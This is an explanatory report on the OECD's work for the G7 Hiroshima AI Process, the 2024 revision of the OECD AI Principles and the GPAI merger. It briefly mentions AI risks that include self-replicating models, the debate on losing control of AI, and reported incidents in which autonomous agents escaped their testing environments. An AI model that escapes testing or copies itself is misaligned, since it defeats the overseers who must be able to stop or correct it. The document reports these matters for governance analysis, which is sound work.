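# The OECD's role in the G7 Hiroshima AI Process: the revised AI Principles, the merger with the Global Partnership on AI, and company reporting

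## How the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI are connected

The Hiroshima AI Process is the Group of Seven's (G7) work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It began in May 2023, during Japan's G7 presidency, and its best-known product is a voluntary Code of Conduct that lists 11 actions for organisations developing advanced AI systems. The G7 has no permanent staff, so it relies on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for analysis, drafting and running a public reporting system. The OECD is an intergovernmental body in Paris with 38 member countries, and it already had an AI standard, the OECD AI Principles of 2019. Since July 2024 it has also combined its intergovernmental work on AI with that of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments that was previously a separate initiative.

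### A forum and an organisation

The members of the G7 are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G7*, the group operates by consensus and has no treaty or permanent secretariat. The presidency rotates each year in a fixed order among the seven countries, excluding the EU. The presiding country sets the priorities, hosts the leaders' summit and organises the ministers' meetings. It also supplies the resources for the group's work, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). These can be considerable, as France planned almost 60 working groups for 2026.

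Japan presided over the G7 in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027. Priorities can shift with each presidency. Italy worked on getting organisations to apply the Code. Canada's main AI statement focused on helping businesses, especially smaller ones, adopt AI, and France put global economic imbalances first. The Code has to be maintained for years, which is difficult when the presidency changes annually, and this is a large part of why the OECD matters to it.

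Twenty governments signed the OECD's founding treaty in December 1960, and the division of labour set out in the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) still applies. All acts of the organisation come from the OECD Council, on which every member sits, and the Council may set up committees. It appoints a Secretary-General for five years, who hires the staff and presents an annual budget for the Council's approval. Members share the general expenses on a scale that the Council decides. The permanent staff, known as the OECD Secretariat, have no vote, but they have some influence over what governments discuss because the Secretary-General may submit proposals to any OECD body.

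All seven G7 countries belong to the OECD, and the EU takes part in its work, so the G7 can easily ask the OECD for help. But the OECD is not a G7 agency. Its Council has 31 other members with one vote each, and Article 11 of the OECD Convention bars its staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government. On a strict reading, the G7 can request work from the OECD Secretariat, but the Council, which approves the budget and staffing plans, makes the final decision on whether the organisation can take it on.

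### How an OECD Recommendation works

The OECD Convention provides two main ways to set standards for members: Decisions, which are legally binding, and Recommendations, which are not. Both normally need the agreement of all members. A member that abstains doesn't block the text, but the text doesn't apply to that member.

The background notes to the OECD's AI standard, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), describe how it was developed. In May 2018 the committee responsible for digital policy agreed to form an expert group. More than 50 people from government, industry, civil society, trade unions, universities and the technical community took part, and the group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Working from the group's final paper, the committee drafted the Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special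 meeting in mid-March. The OECD Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted it on 22 May 2019. The process took about a year, which is quick for a text that every member must approve.

A Recommendation creates what the OECD calls a "political commitment". Governments are expected to do their best to carry it out, but they face no penalty if they fail. The Digital Policy Committee (the current name of the committee that produced the draft) must report to the OECD Council on how governments are implementing the text, within five years of its latest revision and at least every ten years after that.

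Governments outside the OECD can make the same commitment, and the OECD calls any government that has made it an "Adherent". According to an OECD (2024) report to its Council, eight non-members had adhered by December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Companies cannot adhere, but in the Recommendation the OECD calls on all "AI actors", meaning those who play an active role in the life of an AI system, to apply the principles according to their roles.

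The 2019 Recommendation had ten parts, which the OECD calls the OECD AI Principles. Five were values for everyone involved with AI: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. The other five were policies for governments, such as investing in research and preparing for changes in the labour market. The OECD Council revised the text in November 2023 and again in May 2024.

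The principles soon spread beyond the OECD. In June 2019, at their Osaka summit, the leaders of the G20, a larger forum of major economies, welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD's text. This brought the substance of the principles to governments that had not committed to the OECD Recommendation itself, including G20 members China and India, neither of which was an Adherent at the end of 2023.

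### The Hiroshima Process in 2023

Four years later, the rapid spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, led the G7 to take up the subject. The leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May 2023. In paragraph 38 of their communiqué, they told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima Process by the end of the year, as a G7 working group that would discuss generative AI in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI. They suggested that it discuss governance, copyright and other intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. The communiqué is available in English in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Ｇ７広島サミット* ("G7 Hiroshima Summit", 2023).

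The G7 leaders encouraged international organisations such as the OECD to consider analysing the impact of policy developments, and encouraged GPAI to carry out practical projects. They chose softer words for these two outside bodies because seven heads of government can give orders to their own ministers but not to the OECD, which answers to 38 countries.

GPAI was then almost three years old. Governments had launched it in June 2020 to connect AI research with policy, and the OECD had hosted it from the start. According to the OECD, the two formed an integrated partnership in July 2024 that keeps the GPAI name and has had 46 member countries since February 2026.

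On 7 September 2023 the digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2023) met online. They had a report from the OECD Secretariat on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, and they committed to writing guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. They also published ten candidate principles, all of which appear in the final list, some with small edits. For instance, the September heading on research priorities included environmental risks. The final heading covers societal, safety and security risks, and environmental impacts appear in the Code's explanatory text instead. An eleventh item, on data quality, personal data and intellectual property, was added later. In September the ministers had said only that they would continue to consider data protection and copyright.

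The leaders welcomed the principles and the Code on 30 October 2023, a little over five months after the first mandate. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they also called on developers to commit to applying the Code and told ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year, again in cooperation with GPAI and the OECD.

### The Comprehensive Policy Framework

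That wider framework is the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which has four elements. G7 digital ministers endorsed it on 1 December (G7, 2023), and G7 leaders did so on 6 December (G7, 2023).

The first is the OECD Secretariat's report on generative AI, which the ministers acknowledged as an input to the negotiations on the other texts. The second is the International Guiding Principles, which exist in two versions. The October version has 11 principles for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The December version extends them, "when and as relevant and appropriate", to all AI actors, including those who only deploy or use such systems. It also adds a twelfth principle, that people and organisations should improve their own and others' digital literacy and share information about emerging risks.

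The third element is the Code of Conduct. Its 11 headings match the 11 principles for developers, and under each one it adds what an organisation should do in practice. The last element is cooperation on projects. The ministers named a Global Challenge on trust in the age of generative AI, which the OECD, GPAI and the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) were preparing with other partners, and projects that a planned GPAI centre in Tokyo would support. They hoped such projects would help evaluate ways of labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin.

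The G7 and the OECD influenced each other's work. The G7 presented its principles and Code as building on the existing OECD AI Principles, and in December the ministers encouraged the OECD to take the Hiroshima results into account in its work on trustworthy AI and risk management. The ministers also adopted a work plan for 2024, which included winning support from other governments, setting up a website listing the organisations that commit to the Code, and developing, in consultation with the OECD and others, a proposal for monitoring whether those organisations apply it.

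### The 11 actions in the Code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) and generative AI. Companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups may endorse it.

Actions 1 and 2 concern risk. Before release, developers should test their systems through a combination of methods such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, and they should use independent external testers as well as their own. The Code has a list of risks for them to consider:

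- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- dangers to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy
- disinformation and other threats to democratic values and human rights
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction across a city, a community or a whole field of activity

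After release, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse. The G7 also encourages them to help outsiders report problems, for example by offering bounties.

Actions 3, 4 and 5 are about openness. Developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, covering safety evaluations, the system's limits and red-teaming results. They should share information on incidents and dangerous capabilities with one another, governments and researchers. They should also adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks.

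Action 6 calls for security against theft and insider threats, above all for model weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to run a copy of it. Action 7 calls for a reliable way for users to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarking. The accompanying data should identify the model or service that made the content but need not identify the user.

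The remaining four actions are broader. Action 8 is for developers to prioritize research on reducing risks, and Action 9 is for them to prioritize systems that address problems such as the climate crisis, global health and education. Action 10 is to help develop international technical standards and use them where appropriate. Action 11 covers the quality of training data and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

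All of this is voluntary, and much of it is open to interpretation. The Code has no numerical threshold for what counts as an advanced system, no deadlines and no penalties. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where technically feasible" qualify many of the actions, and the G7 left each jurisdiction free to implement them in its own way. Two companies could both claim to follow the Code and do quite different things. The G7 meant the Code to guide organisations while governments developed more lasting and detailed rules. It also promised to develop proposals for monitoring tools, in consultation with the OECD and GPAI. Those proposals led to the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire that the OECD opened to organisations in February 2025. The current edition, version 2.0 of the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, dates from May 2026. It is a reporting exercise, although the French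 Foreign Ministry has described the G7's 2024 mechanism as certifying organisations.

### What "technical secretariat" means

"Technical secretariat" describes the OECD's job in the Hiroshima Process fairly well, but none of the G7's 2023 texts on the process appoints it as secretariat. The G7 ministers listed the OECD and GPAI among their "partners" in September 2023 and called them "knowledge partners" in December. The term "OECD Secretariat" in these statements refers to the OECD's own staff, who produced the report on generative AI.

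The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), which summarises the work of the Italian presidency, uses similar language, saying that the G7's digital and technology working group "called on" the OECD to develop ways of monitoring the Code. The working group then oversaw the drafting of the Reporting Framework, with support from the OECD. The OECD's *Launch of the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) also traces the task to a G7 request. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers referred to the "support of the OECD through the Global Partnership on AI".

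The OECD has no formal title as secretariat of the Hiroshima Process. A secretariat with a founding mandate would keep its role until its members withdrew it, whereas the OECD depends on requests and expressions of support from the G7, whose presidency changes every January. It also depends on OECD members continuing to pay for the staff or finding another funder. Its role in GPAI is clearer, since the OECD itself refers to "the OECD Secretariat supporting the GPAI".

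The table sets the three arrangements side by side. GPAI is a body, so its first entry shows who takes its decisions.

| | Who adopts it or decides | Whom it addresses | Does it bind? | Who does the staff work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI | The OECD Council, on a proposal from the Digital Policy Committee | Adherent governments; it also contains a call to all AI actors | Not in law; it is a political commitment | The OECD Secretariat |
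| GPAI | Ministers of its member governments, in the GPAI Council | Its member governments | Not in law; ministers issue political declarations | The OECD Secretariat, with nationally funded institutes in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo for projects |
| Code of Conduct | The G7: ministers developed it and leaders welcomed it | Organisations that develop advanced AI systems | No; it is voluntary | The G7 presidency and working group, with the OECD Secretariat running the Reporting Framework |

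## The 2024 revision of the OECD AI Principles

The Digital Policy Committee had five years from May 2019 to deliver its first report on how the Recommendation was working. Before that deadline, ChatGPT and similar products changed what most people meant by AI. The committee used the report to propose a revision, and the OECD Council adopted the new text on 3 May 2024, less than three weeks before the deadline. Governments had changed the definition of an "AI system" six months earlier.

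### The new definition of an AI system

The Digital Policy Committee approved the new definition on 16 October 2023, in a joint session with its Working Party on AI Governance, and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November. In a post explaining the change, the OECD said it wanted its definition to match the rules that the European Union, Japan and others were preparing. The EU had started from the 2019 definition in drafting its AI Act, and Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the EU expected to switch to the new one. If the OECD had waited until May 2024 to revise the definition, it might have been too late for the Act.

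Under the 2019 definition, an AI system made predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of "human-defined objectives". Under the definition that the OECD (2023) adopted in November, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input "how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, and its outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments". Systems vary in their autonomy and "adaptiveness after deployment".

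The OECD gave reasons for each of the five changes:

- Objectives no longer have to be "human-defined". A self-driving car follows traffic rules that people programmed, but the purpose of those rules, protecting lives, is only implicit. ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly by imitating human writing and partly from human feedback during training.
- The reference to inferring from input is new. Input includes both rules and data, and it can come from people or machines. In image recognition, for example, the input is the pixels and the output is a label for the object in the picture.
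- The word "content" makes clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI. The OECD considered text, images and video to be a subset of the outputs already listed, so it saw this as a clarification.
- "Physical" replaces "real", because a virtual environment is also real to a system that acts in it.
- "Adaptiveness" covers systems that keep changing after release, such as recommender systems that adjust to a user's taste.

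The first change probably matters most for regulation. A developer can no longer argue that a system falls outside the definition because nobody set its objectives. A two-sentence definition cannot settle every borderline case. In December 2023 the committee approved an accompanying explanatory memorandum.

### The questionnaire and the report

That same month, delegates to the Working Party on AI Governance received a questionnaire about the Recommendation as a whole. It covered the difficulties governments had in applying the principles, whether the principles were still relevant and what governments had done to publicise them. It also included questions, taken from a Hiroshima Process questionnaire for G7 members, about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI.

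The answers appear in the OECD's report to its Council, dated 24 April 2024. Governments ranked productivity gains as the greatest opportunity, followed closely by better healthcare and by innovation and entrepreneurship. They saw cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks. However, according to the notes under the charts, only 17 respondents answered the question on opportunities and only seven answered the one on risks, when the Recommendation had 46 Adherents. The report attributes the views on risk to "most Adherents", but if the note is correct, four governments would have been a majority of those that answered.

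The report also drew on a database of national AI policies that governments update twice a year. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and 41 of the 46 Adherents had a national AI strategy. The report found progress on all ten principles, though it called on governments to do more to monitor AI's effect on jobs. Most of this evidence consists of policies that governments reported themselves, so it shows government activity but not whether AI systems became safer or fairer as a result.

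The report concluded that the Recommendation remained "fit for purpose overall" but needed some updating. The drafting was largely over by the date on the report. The Digital Policy Committee had approved the revised text almost three weeks earlier, on 4 April, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

### What changed in the wording

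The revision kept the structure of five principles and five recommendations, as given in the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*. Some websites get the number wrong, such as a compliance guide from Agent Liability that refers to "the seven OECD Principles". The OECD page is not a safe source for quotations, because in 2026 it still had the 2019 wording of the recommendation on research. The table compares the earlier text with the legal text that ministers adopted, the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

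| Subject | Wording before May 2024 | Wording since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment (1.1) | "protecting natural environments" | Keeps this phrase and adds "environmental sustainability" as a goal |
| Privacy (1.2) | In the text, under the heading "Human-centred values and fairness" | Also in the heading, which now ends "including fairness and privacy" |
| Misinformation (1.2 and 1.4) | Not in the principles | AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation "amplified by AI"; mechanisms should "bolster information integrity" where technically feasible |
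| Misuse (1.2) | Safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" | Safeguards such as "human agency and oversight", including against deliberate or accidental misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose |
| Disclosure (1.3) | Information that gives people a general understanding of AI systems | The same, "including their capabilities and limitations" |
| Harmful systems (1.4) | No clause on stopping them | Mechanisms to override, repair or decommission them |
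| Traceability and risk management | In principle 1.4, on safety | In principle 1.5, on accountability |
| Business conduct (1.5) | Not in the principles | AI actors should "adopt responsible business conduct", cooperating where appropriate with suppliers, users and others |
| Intellectual property (1.5) | Not among the listed risks, which were privacy, digital security, safety and bias | Among the listed risks, together with labour rights |

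Some of these changes are smaller than they look. Principle 1.2 already covered privacy and data protection, so the new heading only makes them more prominent. Principle 1.4 had also covered misuse from the start, since it included the idea that systems should work safely under "foreseeable use or misuse".

The change to disclosure is harder to judge. The 2019 text called for plain information about the factors and logic behind a decision, so that people harmed by the decision could challenge it. The 2024 text extends this explanation to everyone a system affects and adds the sources of its data or input, but it now calls for the explanation only "where feasible and useful". People who are harmed should still get information that lets them challenge the result, but the text no longer specifies that this information must be plain or cover the system's logic. A company with a model that nobody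 can fully explain may find the new version easier to comply with.

The OECD argued in its report that traceability and risk management apply to all the principles and every phase of a system's life, so the revision moved them under accountability. Traceability means keeping enough of a record of data, processes and decisions for someone to investigate a system's output later. The move expanded principle 1.5, on accountability, from one sentence to three paragraphs. The text now also refers to "harmful bias", because the OECD wanted to target bias that leads to discrimination or unfairness rather than every statistical bias.

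Among the recommendations to governments, the one on research now includes open science and open-source tools, the one on digital infrastructure mentions computing power and internet connections, and the one on jobs adds social protection for displaced workers. The largest addition is that governments should cooperate "within and across jurisdictions" so that their AI rules can work together, which the report described as being at the core of the OECD's mandate.

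### The clause on harmful systems

The new clause in principle 1.4 grew out of a political debate. The risk of humans losing control of AI systems was a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. The OECD's report cited those discussions and suggested that the principle refer to mechanisms by which an AI system that behaves in unwanted ways, or could do undue harm, can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned as needed".

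Ministers adopted nearly the same words but added that the mechanisms should be in place "as appropriate" and should work "safely". Adding "as appropriate" lets developers and users of AI decide that a particular system needs no such mechanism. Adding "safely" is sensible, because abruptly switching off a system that a hospital or a power grid depends on could itself cause harm.

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds, and the agent starts paying the wrong customers. Under the clause, someone should be able to cancel the payments (override), correct the fault (repair) or withdraw the agent (decommission). The clause sets no time limit and doesn't require the mechanism to be tested beforehand. It also doesn't identify who must provide the mechanism. Other provisions are addressed to "AI actors", but this one states only that mechanisms "should be in place". Principle 1.5 makes AI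 actors accountable for respecting the other principles according to their roles, but the shop and the agent's developer could still each regard the mechanism as the other's responsibility.

The clause also does not require a human to override the system. In its background notes, the OECD describes the aim as letting people stop a system safely "by human interaction", but the clause does not include those words, so an automatic shutdown would also seem to satisfy it.

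After the revision, the OECD presented the principles as a response to present dangers. Its *Evolving with innovation* contrasted "tangible AI risks", such as cybersecurity and privacy violations, with hypothetical scenarios, which it said the organisation handles in other ways. That description does not fit the revised text well, because one of its clauses grew out of the debate on losing control of AI. The distinction has since become less important. In December 2026, the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* referred to recent incidents in which autonomous agents escaped their testing environments.

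### What came from the Hiroshima Process

The G7's work supplied questions for the survey and some of the OECD's reasons for two of the changes. When the OECD's report proposed putting privacy into the heading of principle 1.2, it cited the priorities of the G7 and of OECD members, the EU's draft AI Act and guidance from the US standards agency. It also cited G7 priorities, together with the views of Adherents, when it proposed a reference to misinformation and disinformation.

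Other changes had different origins. The clause on harmful systems came out of the debate around the UK summit, and the OECD moved traceability and risk management because of its own work on accountability. The Hiroshima Process was therefore one of several influences. Its effect is hard to measure exactly, because the G7 countries could press the same points at the OECD.

### Who has signed up

The number of Adherents has grown slowly. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) listed the OECD's 36 members at the time and six other countries. Two of those six, Colombia and Costa Rica, have since joined the organisation. The law firm White & Case's *AI Watch* put the total at 46 in July 2021, and it was still 46 at the end of 2023.

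The EU became the 47th Adherent when ministers adopted the revision (OECD, 2024). According to the Council of the European Union, the European Commission had told EU governments on 19 April that it intended to adhere, and their delegates raised no reservations when they examined the text four days later. The EU's adherence brought in few new countries, since 24 of its 27 members had already adhered on their own, but it committed the EU as a body shortly before it finished the AI Act.

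Saudi Arabia also adhered in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counted it among ten Adherents from outside the OECD's membership. If those ten include the EU, there were 48 Adherents in total. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI* explains that countries must adhere to join GPAI, so the total may have risen since.

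### Uptake in law and in later OECD work

The updated definition has had the clearest legal effect of any part of the revision. According to the OECD's report, both the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law use it. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, and its convention binds the governments that join it. The convention's drafters also used the OECD's revised description of an AI system's life cycle while it was still a proposal. The OECD's wording is only a political commitment, but it helps determine which systems fall under binding law elsewhere. The definition was easy to borrow because legislators need one and benefit from sharing it with their trading partners.

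The principles themselves are harder to turn into law or to measure. In February, the OECD (2026) published the OECD.AI Index, which combines existing and new indicators to track how far countries have implemented the Recommendation. The index is organised around the five policy areas for governments, so it is more useful for judging governments than companies. It lets users compare countries, though the OECD does not intend it as a ranking. The OECD had wanted it to inform the 2024 review but published it almost two years too late.

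The OECD published its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI for companies on 19 February 2026. Due diligence means looking for harm that a business may cause or contribute to, and acting on it. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* explains that the guidance is meant to help businesses apply both the AI Principles and the OECD's older guidelines for multinational enterprises. It is more concrete than the phrase "responsible business conduct" in principle 1.5. The OECD also planned to launch an online tool in mid-2026 for comparing the guidance with national frameworks, according to *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a page from AusNCP, the Australian government's contact point for the multinational enterprise guidelines.

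### The objection that the Principles are too general

Some of the governments that signed up to the principles made this objection themselves in the 2023 questionnaire, telling the OECD that their main difficulty was turning such high-level and wide-ranging values into practical measures. Several added that the principles might not be enough to deal with AI's risks without regulation. One wanted more work on whether the principles are effective against the risks of the most advanced systems. Governments asked for detailed guidance for particular sectors, and several wanted the principles translated into technical standards and certification. They also mentioned their own lack of technical knowledge and money as obstacles.

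The OECD defends its general wording on the grounds that it allows so many different countries to share a standard. In *Evolving with innovation*, it argued that governments can adapt non-binding principles to local conditions "at a manageable pace", and that adherence is still a strong commitment to act. It also considers its terms more concrete than they may appear. It chose words such as "fairness" and "transparency" over "ethics", which it thought too dependent on culture.

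A stricter text might well have attracted fewer governments, and the definition shows that a non-binding document can shape binding law. But the definition succeeded because it was precise enough to copy, and the clause on harmful systems is not. A government that wanted to enforce that clause would first have to decide who is responsible, for which systems, and how quickly they must act. The revision added subjects to the principles without settling such questions.

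Since then the OECD has put the practical detail into separate documents and tools, which it can update without renegotiating the Recommendation. The latest is an AI Policy Toolkit, launched in June 2026. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes it as a way for officials to identify priorities, search for examples from other countries and adapt them to their own. It is also voluntary. The Digital Policy Committee's next report is due by May 2029.

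## The merger of the Global Partnership on AI with the OECD's AI work

The AI Policy Toolkit is one of the projects GPAI has taken on since it merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. GPAI's workplan also includes the Hiroshima Process's Reporting Framework, so governments outside the G7 have a formal place to discuss it.

### GPAI before the merger

France and Canada announced in June 2018 that they wanted to create an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Canada modelled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. At the G7 summit in Biarritz in 2019, every member except the United States supported the plan, Andrew Wyckoff wrote in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). Because the G7 works by consensus, the US refusal blocked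 the plan there, and the negotiations moved to the OECD, as *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) notes.

According to Wyckoff, Canada and France saw the panel as a check on the free-market American approach to AI. The United States joined in 2020, partly to influence the project and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The panel became a "partnership" because the first Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC. The United States also favoured the OECD as host and the OECD AI Principles as the foundation.

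Fourteen countries and the EU founded GPAI on 15 June 2020, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain had joined by that December, according to the list in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). By 2024, GPAI had 29 members. Its experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Two nationally funded institutes, CEIMIA in Montreal and Inria in Paris, supported them.

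According to IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, each GPAI member could nominate up to three experts, people could also nominate themselves, and GPAI's Executive Council made the appointments.

The third institute is the Tokyo centre that the G7 ministers mentioned in their Hiroshima framework. Japan proposed it to GPAI's members in December 2023, and it opened on 1 July 2024 inside NICT, Japan's national institute for communications technology, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025).

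### Why the hosting arrangement ended

The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members spent that year negotiating a new one but failed to agree. The concept note that GPAI (2024) approved in June gives this history but does not explain why the negotiations failed. Members extended the old arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024, and set up a working group on GPAI's future.

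The working group, which began with 18 members, met five times between January and May. On 7 March, it put two options to the Executive Council. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the joint body, although GPAI's ministers had promised only three months earlier to strengthen its "unique and independent identity". Independence would have meant finding a new host, staff and funding in less than four months.

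The Executive Council approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June, two days before the hosting arrangement expired, to comment. Silence counted as consent. Ministers announced the integrated partnership at their New Delhi summit on 3 and 4 July.

### Who sits in each body and who decides

The concept note divides the partnership into governing bodies, which consist of governments, and an expert community that advises them. The OECD Secretariat serves both.

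| Body | Who takes part | What it does | Can it decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary | All member governments; as observers, business, trade unions, civil society, the technical community, the Expert Support Centres and the co-chairs of expert groups | Meets at least twice a year; agrees the work programme and budget, admits members, approves publications | Yes, by consensus |
| Steering Group | Interested governments and the EU, together with the groups that observe the Plenary | Prepares proposals between Plenary meetings | No |
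| GPAI Council | Ministers of all members, with senior figures from the observer groups | Gives overall direction; endorses what the Plenary has decided; may adopt a declaration | Yes, but mostly by endorsing |
| Expert community | Specialists from government, business, universities and civil society | Advises governments and works on projects | No |
| Expert Support Centres | Institutes in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo | Propose and run practical projects | No |

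The Plenary holds most of the power. The ministers' meeting ranks higher, but it happens about once a year and leaves little time for detail. The same country, or pair of countries, chairs the Plenary, the Steering Group and the GPAI Council.

The expert community combines GPAI's experts with the OECD's own network and now has more than 500 people, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Member governments nominate the experts, and the Secretariat may invite others to balance disciplines, regions and gender, as the OECD already did to fill gaps in its own network. The concept note does not provide for self-nomination.

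### From outline to publication

Suppose GPAI's work programme includes a report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the concept note, it would go through these steps:

1. The Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts.
2. The Steering Group comments on the outline.
3. The Plenary comments on the revised outline.
4. The Secretariat writes the full report, consulting the experts.
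5. The Plenary approves the report and "declassifies" it, which is the OECD's term for releasing a document to the public.
6. The Secretariat publishes it on a GPAI page that the OECD hosts, with both the GPAI and OECD logos.

GPAI does have such a project, which the Tokyo centre carries out with the Secretariat. At an expert workshop in November 2025, the centre presented its plan to collect examples of agents in use, and participants wanted it to cover more regions and subjects, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025). In June 2026 the centre's head, Yuko Harayama, presented an analysis of interviews with companies and other organisations in several countries, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Centre's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026).

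Experts who want to work outside the programme can use a separate "affiliated" brand. They notify the member governments of their proposal through the Secretariat, and the governments have three weeks to comment. The work gets no money from the partnership's budget and must carry a visibly different logo. The Plenary doesn't have to approve the result, but the concept note leaves open what happens if a government objects.

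In practice, affiliated work is labelled "GPAI-associated". The Tokyo centre used the label for a May 2025 workshop that drew over 170 participants from 41 countries. Their proposals included a consortium to build datasets for neglected languages and a detailed map of how different AI governance frameworks overlap. The concept note describes affiliated work as outside the programme or a complement to it, but GPAI's 2025 workplan listed this workshop by name. The two tracks are therefore less separate than the concept note's description implies, and governments have some influence over both.

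### Who pays

OECD members pay for the Secretariat's work through the organisation's core budget. The concept note proposed an annual fee of EUR 20,000 for everyone else, compared with the EUR 54,000 that GPAI members had been contributing to the old secretariat. The fee is lower because one secretariat replaces two that overlapped. It had not changed in 2026.

Eight member countries are outside the OECD, so their fees come to EUR 160,000 a year. Wyckoff thinks a new international body needs far more, five to seven million dollars a year. Canada, France and Japan continue to fund their own centres, and the country hosting a GPAI Council meeting normally pays for it.

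### Why the members and the Adherents differ

The merged partnership started with 44 countries: the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46. The OECD counts the EU separately.

This list resembles the list of Adherents to the OECD Recommendation on AI, but the two are not the same. All 38 OECD members are on both. So are Argentina, Brazil, Malta, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. The remaining countries fall into two groups:

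- India, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI but were not among the Adherents in the most recent counts.
- Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine are Adherents but do not belong to GPAI.

India, Senegal and Serbia became members through the old GPAI. Its terms of reference included an annex that copied the OECD's principles word for word, and under the concept note, accepting that annex is sufficient for existing members. A new applicant must adhere to the Recommendation itself, show that it actively promotes responsible AI and can nominate knowledgeable experts, and pay the fee. Every existing member must then agree to admit it. Egypt or Peru can therefore be an Adherent for years without being in GPAI.

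### The ministers' meetings since the merger

The first GPAI Council of the new partnership met in Belgrade on 4 December 2024. Its declaration confirmed that the official name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty", and listed subjects for future work, from employment and intellectual property to agriculture and biotechnology. GPAI (2024) also promised to meet again in Bratislava.

Agreement took some effort. According to the meeting record from GPAI (2025), someone suggested mentioning UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The chair declined because members had not agreed on it during the drafting, even though the New Delhi Declaration that GPAI (2024) issued five months earlier had reaffirmed their commitment to the Recommendation. The record doesn't list who objected, so it is hard to tell whether the larger membership caused the disagreement.

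One delegation also needed more time for its internal approvals. It may have been the EU, whose governments finished approving the text on 19 December, according to the Council of the European Union's *END OF WRITTEN PROCEDURE* (2024). Serbia announced the formal adoption a week later, according to the Serbian news agency Tanjug (2024).

The Bratislava meeting seems not to have gone as planned. In the Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2025), Slovakia told EU governments that it intended to hold a GPAI summit there on 25 and 26 November 2025, with a ministerial GPAI Council and a "Bratislava Declaration". Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, described three events in the city that week, none of them a GPAI Council: a high-level AI summit, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on skills.

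Ministers met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, and the co-chairs, South Korea and Singapore, issued a summary rather than a declaration. In that summary, GPAI (2026) still cited the Belgrade text as its guide.

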